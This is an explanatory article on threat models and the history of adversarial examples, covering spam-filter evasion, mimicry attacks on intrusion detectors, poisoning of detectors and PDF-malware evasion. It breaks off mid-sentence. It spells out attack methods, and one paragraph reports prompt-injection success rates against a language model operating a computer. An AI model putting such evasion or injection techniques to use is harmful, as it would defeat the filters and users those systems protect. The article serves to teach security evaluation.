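# Threat modelling in machine learning and the history of adversarial examples

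## What is a threat model, and why is average accuracy not enough?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The best-known attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong, such as a spam email with innocent words added or a photograph with pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. The field borrowed its method from computer security. Security engineers judge a system by what a capable, well-informed attacker could make it do. They start by writing down a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and any claim that the system is secure is relative to that description. Machine-learning researchers long judged models instead by accuracy, the share of correct answers on data that nobody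 had tampered with.

### How a classifier learns, and how developers test it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. A spam filter is a classifier with two classes, spam and legitimate mail. It first turns each email into a list of numbers, called features. The simplest design has one feature for each word in a fixed vocabulary, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. A linear filter has a weight for each word. It sums the weights of the words that occur, adds a constant, and labels the email spam if the total is above zero.

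Those weights are the model's parameters, and training finds good values for them using examples whose correct labels people already know. A loss function turns each answer into a number, which is small when the model gives the right answer with confidence and large when it gives the wrong one. The training algorithm looks for parameters that make the average loss small. For neural networks and many simpler models, it uses the gradient, a list of slopes with one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The algorithm adjusts the parameters by a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss, recomputes the slopes and repeats. An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and use the same calculation to find which changes to the input would raise the loss fastest.

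Developers then measure test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples they held back from training. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security, point out that this procedure assumes the training data, the test data and the inputs the model receives in use all come from the same source, with the same mix of cases. A spammer breaks that assumption on purpose. They also point out a problem that would remain even if the assumption held, which is that test accuracy estimates an average. A model can be wrong about nearly every input of a rare kind and still score close to 100 per cent. Ordinary users rarely send such inputs, but an attacker can search for them.

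### Goal, knowledge and capability

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because a scientific claim has to be open to refutation. The claim "This filter resists attack" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify what the attacker may do. If the attacker may do anything, including changing the weights on the server, the claim is false. An experiment could refute a more specific claim, such as "This filter still catches 90 per cent of spam when the spammer may change ten words per message".

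A threat model usually describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, a template that descends from a taxonomy published by researchers at Berkeley in 2006. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) applies it to a spam filter. The spammer's goal is to get as much spam as possible past the filter. Security engineers call this an integrity violation because the system keeps running but lets the wrong things through. Another attacker might target availability, for instance by making the filter block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off, or privacy, by extracting information about the model or the data behind it. Goals can also be narrow, such as getting a single email to a single person, or broad, such as getting any spam to anyone.

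As for capability, this spammer can add or disguise any words in every spam message, up to a fixed number per message, but cannot alter legitimate messages or the training data. Disguising a word like "viagra" means misspelling it so that it is not in the filter's vocabulary. An attack on the input to a trained model is called an evasion attack, and the altered inputs it produces are adversarial examples. A poisoning attack instead changes the data from which the model learns. Any filter that retrains on incoming mail is open to poisoning, because a spammer can send messages solely to distort what the filter learns.

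Biggio and colleagues assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Their spammer knows the vocabulary, the type of filter and every weight. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or less. A black-box spammer could open an account with the mail provider, send messages to it and see which ones land in the spam folder. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its parameters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, observes that even a supposedly zero-knowledge attacker knows what task the system performs and must have some idea of which changes could matter. For example, padding a virus with code that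 never runs won't help it evade a detector that looks only at what programs do when they run.

The assumption that the attacker knows every weight in the model has an old justification. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle says that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and add two conditions for anything a defender does keep secret. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker with access to the system must be unable to work it out from the outputs. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because the attacker can recover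 it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

In red-teaming, people or programs put a threat model into practice by attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its faults. The term comes from conventional security. NIST's glossary defines a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate an adversary against an organisation's defences.

Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) stress in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* that the attacker in a threat model is hypothetical and may resemble nobody in the real world. Biggio and colleagues showed how much results can depend on the assumptions about the attacker in a second case, an identity check that combines a face match with a fingerprint match. At one setting, ordinary testing gave a 0.1 per cent chance of accepting an impostor. They then assumed that the impostor had a perfect copy of one of the two traits. With a copied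 face the chance rose to 10 per cent, and with a copied fingerprint to about 70 per cent, although the other trait was still the impostor's own. They conceded that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic, but a designer who accepts that assumption has to give up the common belief that two checks are safer than one.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

The two ways of judging a model differ by one symbol. Write *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label, *θ* for the model's parameters and *L* for the loss. Ordinary training tries to minimise the average loss over the distribution *D* that the data come from:

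$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set beside it a second quantity, in which an attacker may first add a change *δ* to the input, chosen from a set *S* of allowed changes:

$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The second formula still averages over the same inputs, but it counts each input at the worst loss that any allowed change can produce. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the first formula gives the ordinary error rate, and the second gives the share of inputs on which some allowed change leaves the model with a wrong answer. The remaining share is the model's robust accuracy. Suppose a filter labels 98 of 100 messages correctly, but for 60 of those 98, an attacker could flip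 the answer by changing ten words. The filter's accuracy is 98 per cent, but its robust accuracy against that attacker is 38 per cent.

The set *S* usually contains all changes up to a certain size, called the perturbation budget and commonly written ε (epsilon). The budget is meaningful only once the way of measuring size is specified. For text, a natural measure is the number of words changed, which is an example of the L0 distance. Two other measures are common for images. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of ε allows the attacker to alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than ε. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

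Which of two changes is smaller can depend on which of these measures is used. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on both measures. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 therefore permits only the first change, and an L2 budget of 1 permits only the second. A robustness figure means little without the distance measure and budget used.

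The second formula is also much harder to evaluate than the first. A few hundred or a few thousand test inputs give a decent estimate of an average. Finding a maximum over all allowed changes means searching a space that is usually far too large to cover fully, so in practice researchers approximate it with the best attack they can devise, as Carlini and colleagues explain. Robust accuracy measured this way can be too high, because a better attack might have succeeded where this one failed, but it can never be too low, because every successful attack proves a weakness. Random testing is a particularly poor substitute for the search. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure.

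### Ten thousand variants of one message

An attacker can also try repeatedly. A spammer might send 10,000 variants of the same advertisement to a filter that is wrong on 1 random message in 1,000. If each variant had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through, the chance of the filter stopping them all would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045 per cent. On average, ten would get through. The spammer would have an even chance of getting at least one through after 693 attempts.

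The error rate in this example is realistic. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. At those rates, up to about 10,000 spam emails a minute could still get through. Variation is realistic too, since according to Google 63 per cent of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

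Assuming independent attempts is unrealistic, because variants of one advertisement share most of their words. If the filter has stopped the first 9,000, it will probably stop the next one too. In the extreme case, the filter treats every variant of an advertisement the same way, and 10,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Published figures for attacks on a language model lie between independence and this extreme. The attacks used prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in data the model reads to make it act against its user's wishes. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that, in tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. The model was operating a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have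 passed 99 per cent by the 24th.

The calculation understates the spammer's chances because it assumes that variants are picked at random. A spammer can use each answer from the filter as a clue to which words help, and one who knows the weights needs no trial and error. Suppose a message scores 3.0, where anything above zero is spam, and the vocabulary contains "meeting" with a weight of −1.2, "attached" with −1.0 and "regards" with −0.9. Adding those three words brings the score to −0.1, and the message gets through on the first attempt. Against a linear filter, the spammer's provably best strategy is to work down the vocabulary from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring signs, adding words that count towards legitimate mail and disguising words that count towards spam, until the budget runs out.

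### Accuracy against attack strength

Biggio and colleagues applied that method to real email. They trained eight linear filters on 10,000 messages from a public collection, using two standard training methods and vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words, and tested them on the next 10,000 messages. Without an attack, the eight performed almost identically, so a designer using the usual test could have picked any of them. The researchers then let a simulated spammer change more and more words in each message. Every filter let all of the spam through after between 30 and 50 changes, but some declined much faster than others. The filter trained by logistic regression on the 20,000-word vocabulary did better than the other seven however many changes were allowed.

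A security evaluation curve plots a model's performance against attack strength. At zero strength, it shows the ordinary test result. Biggio and Roli illustrate its use with two hypothetical classifiers, C1 and C2. C2 is more accurate when there is no attack, so a designer who looks only at the ordinary test result would choose it. As the attack grows stronger, C2's accuracy drops steeply while C1's declines slowly. The curves cross, and a designer who expects attacks may prefer C1. The whole curve is also more informative than robust accuracy at a single attack strength, which would favour C2 below the crossing and C1 above it.

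Biggio and colleagues simulated a poisoning attack on a network intrusion detector. The detector learned what normal traffic looks like from 20,000 data packets, using how often each byte value occurred, and raised an alarm at anything unusual. The simulated attacker added harmless packets to the training data that had the same byte counts as real intrusions. An attacker can make such packets by shuffling an intrusion's bytes. The researchers compared two values of a setting that governs how tightly the model fits its training examples. The tighter fit performed slightly better on clean data, but worse than the looser fit once about 1 per cent of the training data came from the attacker, because a tight fit depends more on individual examples, including planted ones. The looser fit's performance barely changed until the attacker's share passed 30 per cent. The researchers recommended the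 looser fit unless the designer had grounds to believe that no attacker could supply more than 1 per cent of the training data.

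## How were learned detectors attacked before deep learning?

An intrusion detector monitors a computer or network and raises an alarm when someone seems to have broken in. Some detectors search for traces of known attacks, and an intruder can usually evade those by slightly varying the attack. Others learn what normal activity looks like and report whatever departs from it, so they may catch an attack nobody has seen before. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined how well a learned detector holds up against an intruder who knows it is running.

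### Mimicry attacks on an intrusion detector

Their target was pH, a detector by Anil Somayaji and Stephanie Forrest. It monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. During a training period without attacks, pH stores the runs of six consecutive calls that a program makes. Afterwards, it counts any run that is not in the store as a mismatch. As mismatches accumulate, it slows the program down and alerts the administrator. A hijacked mail program might open a file, listen for a network connection and start a new process in quick succession. It is unlikely to have done that during training, so pH would count several mismatches.

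An intruder who has taken over a program wants it to make a short list of harmful system calls. In a mimicry attack, the intruder adds other calls before, between and after the harmful ones, so that every run of six calls in the sequence is one that pH has stored. The added calls must not disturb the intruder's plan, and Wagner and Soto found this easy to arrange. For example, a program can try to open a file that does not exist. The call fails and has no effect, but pH, like every detector they knew of, did not check whether calls succeeded. Nearly every system call can be made harmless in this way. One exception is "exit", which always ends the program. The intruder can also replace harmful calls with others that have the same effect. The attack script in their experiment used nine separate calls to climb out of a directory, and one call with a longer path did the same job.

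Let *A* be the set of all call sequences that raise no alarm, and *M* the set of all call sequences that achieve the intruder's goal, however many filler calls they contain. A mimicry attack exists exactly when *A* and *M* overlap. Because pH compares only six calls at a time, a program can search for an overlap automatically, and the researchers' program took less than a second.

The researchers trained pH on a file server for two days, using hundreds of large downloads, and confirmed that it caught an off-the-shelf attack script. Their search found no way to disguise the script as written, because three of its calls would always cause a mismatch. Two of the three served only to give the intruder an interactive command line. The researchers therefore rewrote the attack to add a new administrator account directly to the password file, and to use an existing directory instead of creating one.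 After a few hours with the search program, they had a sequence of about 135 calls that caused no mismatches. Eight of those calls carried out the attack.

They checked that sequence with a related, stricter program that applies the same six-call test, but never ran it against a live machine. They acknowledged that testing one script, one server program, one operating system and one detector could show that a risk existed but not how large it was. Kymie Tan and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in the same year, using different methods.

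Wagner and Soto assumed that the intruder knows how the detector works. They argued that a popular detector's source code will leak. The intruder can also guess most of what the detector has stored, because the same software in the same configuration behaves much the same on every machine. They did not measure how good such a guess would be. They defended publishing attacks by pointing to cryptography, where people accept that designing good codes first requires expertise in breaking them. Intrusion detection researchers had no such habit, and Wagner and Soto recommended that every paper proposing a new detector analyse how an attacker might evade it.

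### A game between spammer and filter

Disguising an attack can also make it less effective. This mattered little to Wagner and Soto's intruder but matters a great deal to a spammer, since a garbled advertisement sells less. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. The filter earns points for correct labels and loses them for mistakes, with a heavy penalty for blocking legitimate mail. The spammer earns points when spam gets through and loses points for every change to a message. A rational spammer disguises a message only if some disguise that works would lose fewer points than the spammer would gain.

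They studied naive Bayes, then the standard spam filter. It is a linear filter whose weights come from counting how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another within each class. Its score for a message *x* is

$$\text{score}(x)=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

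where *xᵢ* records whether word *i* is present. Absent words therefore count as well. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, that the filter blocks anything with a score above zero, and that its vocabulary has three words:

| Word | Share of spam with it | Share of legitimate mail with it | Score if present | Score if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 80% | 10% | +2.08 | −1.50 |
| meeting | 10% | 40% | −1.39 | +0.41 |
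| attached | 10% | 30% | −1.10 | +0.25 |

An advertisement that contains only "free" scores 2.08 + 0.41 + 0.25 = 2.74, and the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 0.94, and adding "attached" instead lowers it to 1.39, so neither word is enough alone. Adding both lowers it to −0.41, and the advertisement gets through. Misspelling "free" would also work, lowering the score to about −0.8. If the spammer's penalty is 1 for each added word and 3 for misspelling "free", adding both words is the successful disguise with the lowest total penalty, 2.

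With thousands of words, nobody can compare the options by hand. Let *wᵢ* be the cost of change *i* and *gᵢ* the amount by which it lowers the score, and let *δᵢ* be 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 if not. The cheapest disguise solves

$$\min_{\delta}\sum_i w_i\delta_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i g_i\delta_i\ge\text{score}(x),\qquad\delta_i\in\{0,1\}$$

This is an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. It is a form of the knapsack problem, for which no fast and exact general method is known. Dalvi and colleagues worked around this by rounding the scores, which let them build up the solution one word at a time and make it as precise as they liked. When every added word carries the same penalty, choosing words in order of weight is enough, as before.

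Their improved filter accounts for the disguise by adding up the probabilities of all the original messages that a spammer would have turned into the one received. In the example, only 0.8 per cent of undisguised spam contains all three words, compared with 1.2 per cent of legitimate mail, so the ordinary filter accepts such a message. But a spammer who always uses the easiest disguise turns every advertisement containing "free" into that message. It then makes up 80 per cent of spam, and the improved filter blocks it. The improved filter can also accept a message with "free" and neither of the other two words, because this spammer would never send one. As a result, it blocks 1.2 per cent of legitimate mail, whereas the ordinary filter blocks 8.8 per cent.

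Dalvi and colleagues tested their adversary-aware spam filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for each spam that got through and lost 1 point for each added word, so it could add up to 20 words. At the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spams without an attack and all 481 once the spammer added words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two legitimate messages. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 spams and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

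The defence relies on two generous assumptions: the filter is built with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs, and the spammer plays the best strategy against the old filter, unaware that it has been replaced. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that complete information is unlikely in practice, though they thought each side could make a rough guess about the other. A wrong guess can make the filter miss even undisguised spam. In the three-word example, the improved filter would let through the plain "free" advertisement.

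Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for many rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the filter's latest outputs and added the words that model rated most innocent to the spam, and the filter adapted in turn. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. The added words soon appeared in so much spam that they no longer counted as innocent. Once the spammer dropped them, the next model rated them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a stable pair of strategies exists in a restricted version of the game, where every change either reduces the adversary's payoff by one unit or is impossible, but they left the general case open.

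Zdziarski (2008), a professional spam filter developer, complained in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* that machine learning had turned into "a cat and mouse game between spammers and filter authors". He and most of his colleagues had expected learning filters to spare them that game.

### Attacks that use only the filter's answers

Spammers rarely get to see a filter's weights. At a spam conference at MIT in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the filter POPFile, showed how they could attack a filter without them. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words each time, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which learned which added words helped the message get through. The evil filter was an early surrogate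 model, a model that an attacker trains or obtains to stand in for the target.

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006), Graham-Cumming wrote that he had presented two attacks, one that failed and one that worked but was impractical. He distinguished passive attacks, in which the spammer adds words without feedback, from active ones, in which the spammer learns what happened to earlier messages. He called both poisoning, though today they would count as evasion.

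The words that worked included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In a mailing-list thread titled *spam classification breaker*, one participant suggested that Graham-Cumming might have attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott there. Graham-Cumming's personal filter classed the words as innocent, but they would not have helped against the participant's own filter, so a spammer would have to repeat the whole exercise for each recipient. The same participant had occasionally seen an easier trick, in which the spammer replied to something the victim had posted on a public mailing list and quoted the original post in full. The victim's filter would almost certainly class the victim's own words as innocent. Even this took far more work than sending one email to millions of addresses.

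In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek built a theory of this kind of probing. They considered it unrealistic to give the attacker perfect knowledge of the filter, as Dalvi and colleagues had done. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, can submit further messages, and sees only whether each gets through. The goal is to find an accepted message as close as possible to the advertisement the spammer would ideally send, which doesn't require copying the filter. The number of queries must also stay manageable, growing no faster than some fixed power of the number of features.

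If the features of a linear filter can take any numerical value, an attacker who sees only yes-or-no answers can recover the ratios between its weights. The attacker starts with one blocked input and one accepted input, and changes the features of the blocked input one at a time to their values in the accepted input until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, and the direction of the change gives its sign. The attacker then adjusts that feature by binary search until the input lies almost exactly on the boundary between the two labels, and changes it by one more unit to move the input off the boundary. From there, the attacker tests each of the other features in turn. If it takes a change of four units in another feature to flip the label, that feature has a quarter of the first one's weight. The ratios are enough because doubling all the weights and the threshold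 would leave every label unchanged. To get past the filter with the least effort, the attacker changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of effort.

Email filters mostly use yes-or-no features, which an attacker can't change gradually to approach the decision boundary. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word can ever change the label is then NP-hard, so no fast algorithm for it is known. Their attack on email therefore works without recovering the filter's weights. It starts from a message the filter accepts, lists the changes that would turn the spam into that message, and shortens the list. It drops any unnecessary change and replaces two changes with one wherever the message still gets through. If all changes count equally, the final list is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one, because a list less than half as long would contain a change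 that could replace two on the current list, and the procedure would not have stopped.

They tried this on two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, another common linear design. Both were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The filters had almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could use only words from a list that a spammer might plausibly have. They ran each combination of filter and list 1,000 times.

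| Words the attacker could use | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

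More than half the time, the disguise changed at most 17 per cent more words than the optimum, and it never changed more than 50 per cent more. Maximum entropy was easier to beat because it gave large weights to more words, so a few changes had more effect. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the label (16 per cent of runs against naive Bayes and 28 per cent against maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could usually fix this by starting from a different pair of messages.

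Lowd and Meek's method could require sending as many as a quarter of a million test emails to one account, and the worst run took nearly 6.5 million. They had designed it to be easy to analyse, and said that a spammer with some knowledge of email could use far fewer. In a companion paper on "good word attacks" the same year, they found that a spammer with no feedback could get half of the currently blocked spam past either type of filter by adding words typical of legitimate mail.

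In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues pointed out that the theory can make the attacker's job look too easy, because a real spammer has to send actual emails and may not know how to write one that produces a particular list of features. It can also make the job look too hard, because the spammer doesn't need to keep changes near the minimum and can stop at the first disguise that is good enough. The group had also shown that an attacker can often search directly for a disguise that needs few changes, without working out the filter's weights. Later query attacks on neural networks took the same approach.

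### The Berkeley taxonomy

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, gave the field a way to say which attacks resemble one another. They classified attacks along three axes. The first is influence: a causative attack changes the training data, which is now usually called poisoning, and an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or evades the finished model. The second is the type of security violation, either integrity or availability. The third is specificity, which runs from attacks on one particular input to attacks for which any error will do. Taking the two ends of each axis gives eight classes. Applied to a spam filter, they look like this:

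| Attack | Integrity: harmful mail gets in | Availability: the filter becomes unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to accept one particular scam | Train it to block one company's mail |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train it to accept some spam, no matter which | Train it to block so much mail that people switch it off |
| Exploratory, targeted | Find a wording that gets one particular scam through | Find messages from one company that it wrongly blocks |
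| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Find any spam that gets through | Find any legitimate mail that it wrongly blocks |

Wagner and Soto's mimicry attack and the spam disguises of Dalvi and colleagues and of Lowd and Meek are all exploratory, targeted attacks on integrity. The classification showed that researchers had hardly studied many of the other classes, especially the causative ones. Huang and colleagues later added privacy as a third type of violation.

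The Berkeley researchers assumed that the learning algorithm is public. Barreno and colleagues called this standard security practice and noted that an attacker who knows the algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes to work out the state of the model. Huang and colleagues justified the assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle. The assumption also held in their case studies, where the algorithms were published and anyone could download the source code of one of the filters.

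Huang and colleagues did not extend this to the rest of the system. The choice of features is hard to keep secret, because many features are standard for a given task and attackers can often approximate the others. Training data are easier to protect, although a spammer can contribute some by sending mail. Huang and colleagues warned that an attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can rebuild the exact model, but that assuming such an attacker may be too pessimistic. They preferred to compare attackers with different amounts of knowledge and measure how much each additional piece of information helps.

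### Early poisoning attacks

Barreno and colleagues analysed one poisoning attack mathematically. Their detector treats as normal everything within a fixed distance *R* of the average of its past data, and it regularly retrains on whatever it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept a point that lies well outside. The best strategy is to keep adding points at the very edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the goal, so that the average creeps towards it. If the detector starts with *N* honest points and never discards any data, moving the centre by *D* times the radius takes at least

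$$M\ge N\,(e^{D}-1)$$

attack points. With 1,000 honest points, that is about 1,700 to move the centre by one radius and about 19,000 to move it by three. The exponential growth favours the defender, but it comes from keeping all the old data, and Huang and colleagues noted that such a detector becomes steadily slower to follow legitimate changes too.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, poisoned SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In their dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that each contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels them as spam, and the retrained filter treats every word in them as stronger evidence of spam, including words common in legitimate mail. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that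 most users would have had no reason to keep using it. When the attack emails made up 2 per cent of the messages, however, they contained six or seven times as many words as all the original mail. A focused attack needs less text because it targets a particular message. For example, a dishonest contractor could send spam containing the words that a rival's bid is likely to use, so that the filter hides the bid when it arrives. When the attacker sent 300 emails and correctly guessed 30 per cent of the target's words, the filter changed its label for 60 per cent of the targets. As a defence, the researchers measured how each new message affected accuracy in small trial runs and rejected the harmful ones. This caught every dictionary email without rejecting any ordinary spam, but it failed against the focused attack, whose damage shows only when the target message arrives.

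The same group poisoned a detector that learned the usual pattern of traffic across a large network, as Huang and colleagues recount. Before flooding a route, the attacker added irregular extra traffic along it so that the detector would learn to classify large swings there as normal. When an attacker who could see only the traffic at the entry point raised average traffic by 10 per cent for one week, the share of floods that escaped detection rose from under 4 per cent to 28 per cent. In a slower version, which the researchers called "boiling frog" poisoning, the attacker starts with very little extra traffic and adds more each week. The detector retrains weekly on whatever it did not flag, so it gradually learns to classify larger amounts as normal.

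Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used gradients to design poisoned training examples. A support vector machine is a classifier that places the boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible gap between them. The attack takes an image from one class, gives it the other class's label, and calculates how the boundary would move if each pixel changed slightly. It then alters the image a little in the direction that causes the most errors on a separate set of examples, retrains the classifier and repeats. Biggio and others soon used gradients to alter the inputs of trained models as well. On pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed runs in which a single added image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. Mislabelling an image without altering it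 did much less damage. The training sets were tiny, and the attacker knew all the training data, though the researchers suggested that similar data from the same source could serve instead. They considered the assumption that the attacker controls the labels a more important practical limitation. A spam filter gets its labels from its users, so a spammer would have to craft a message that also fools the person who labels it.

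## How were adversarial examples found in neural networks, and why do they exist?

The spam attacks of 2004 and 2005 worked on linear filters, where an attacker can use the weights to choose which words to add. In a nonlinear model, the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so no fixed list of weights gives each feature's effect. By 2013 some security researchers thought this made nonlinear models much harder to evade.

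### Malicious PDF files

An experiment in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) seemed to confirm this. A PDF file is a tree of objects such as pages, metadata and scripts, and the paper's detector used the paths through that tree as features. Malicious files often contain a path to a script that runs as soon as the document opens. Ordinary files more often contain metadata, which attackers tend to leave out to keep the file small. In laboratory tests, the detector caught more malicious files than any of 43 commercial antivirus programs.

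They then tried to evade two versions of it, both support vector machines. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model but could only add content, because removing parts of a malicious file might stop it from working. One version was linear. The other used a radial basis function (RBF), which scores a file *x* by its similarity to the training files:

$$g(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}+b$$

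Here *xᵢ* is a training file, *yᵢ* is +1 if that file is malicious and −1 if it is harmless, and *αᵢ* and *b* are learned numbers. The constant *γ* sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance.

To attack the model, Šrndić and Laskov took the file that it most confidently classed as harmless and copied all its features into the feature lists of 5,000 malicious files. This cut the linear version's detection rate to about 50 per cent, but the number of files the RBF version missed rose only from 28 to 30. (The paper gives the success rate as 0.025 per cent, although 2 in 5,000 is 0.04 per cent.) They had no rigorous explanation, but they concluded that the RBF version's robustness must come from its nonlinearity.

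Later the same year, both of them co-authored *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), which undermined this conclusion by presenting an attack designed for nonlinear models. Like training, the attack follows a gradient in small steps and recomputes it after each one, but it changes the input instead of the parameters. Each step moves the input in the direction that lowers the model's score fastest. If the total change exceeds the budget, the attack moves the input back to the edge of the allowed region. The gradient has to be recomputed because it varies from point to point in a nonlinear model. In a linear model it is the same everywhere, so one calculation is enough.

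Gradient descent can also get stuck. Where the score is nearly flat, the gradient is close to zero and gives no useful direction. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which pulls the file towards known harmless files. The attack then minimises

$$F(x)=g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

where the *xᵢ* are now *n* harmless files, *k* is a similarity that falls with distance, *h* sets how fast it falls, and *λ* sets the strength of the pull.

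They tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of harmless files. The linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 added keywords. The RBF detectors also failed, but after somewhat more added keywords. Plain gradient descent worked much less well against neural networks, because their scores were flat around most malicious files. With the second term, the attack evaded them far more often. An attacker who knew only the features and the type of model, and trained a surrogate on 100 files, did only slightly worse than one who knew everything.

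The features and files differed from those in the earlier experiment, so this was not a direct retest. But according to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. Their original attack was suited to linear models, so its failure against a nonlinear one was weak evidence of how that model would fare against a better attack.

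Biggio and colleagues also tested the attack on images, using a linear model trained on 100 handwritten digits. They altered a 3 until the model labelled it a 7, changing the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, or an average of about 6 out of 255 for each of its 784 pixels. Without the second term, the result barely resembled a 7. Biggio and Roli later described these digits as the first adversarial examples of their kind against nonlinear models, but the 2013 paper used a linear model for the digits and tested nonlinear models only on PDF files.

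### Imperceptible changes to photographs

A group from Google, New York University and the University of Montreal found adversarial examples while trying to understand what neural networks learn (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*). A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, such as replacing negative values with zero. Researchers had often tried to interpret single units by looking at the images that activate them most. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units were just as easy to interpret, so there was little reason to think that each unit had its own meaning.

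For a second study, they searched for the smallest change *r* that would make a network give an image *x* a chosen wrong label *l*:

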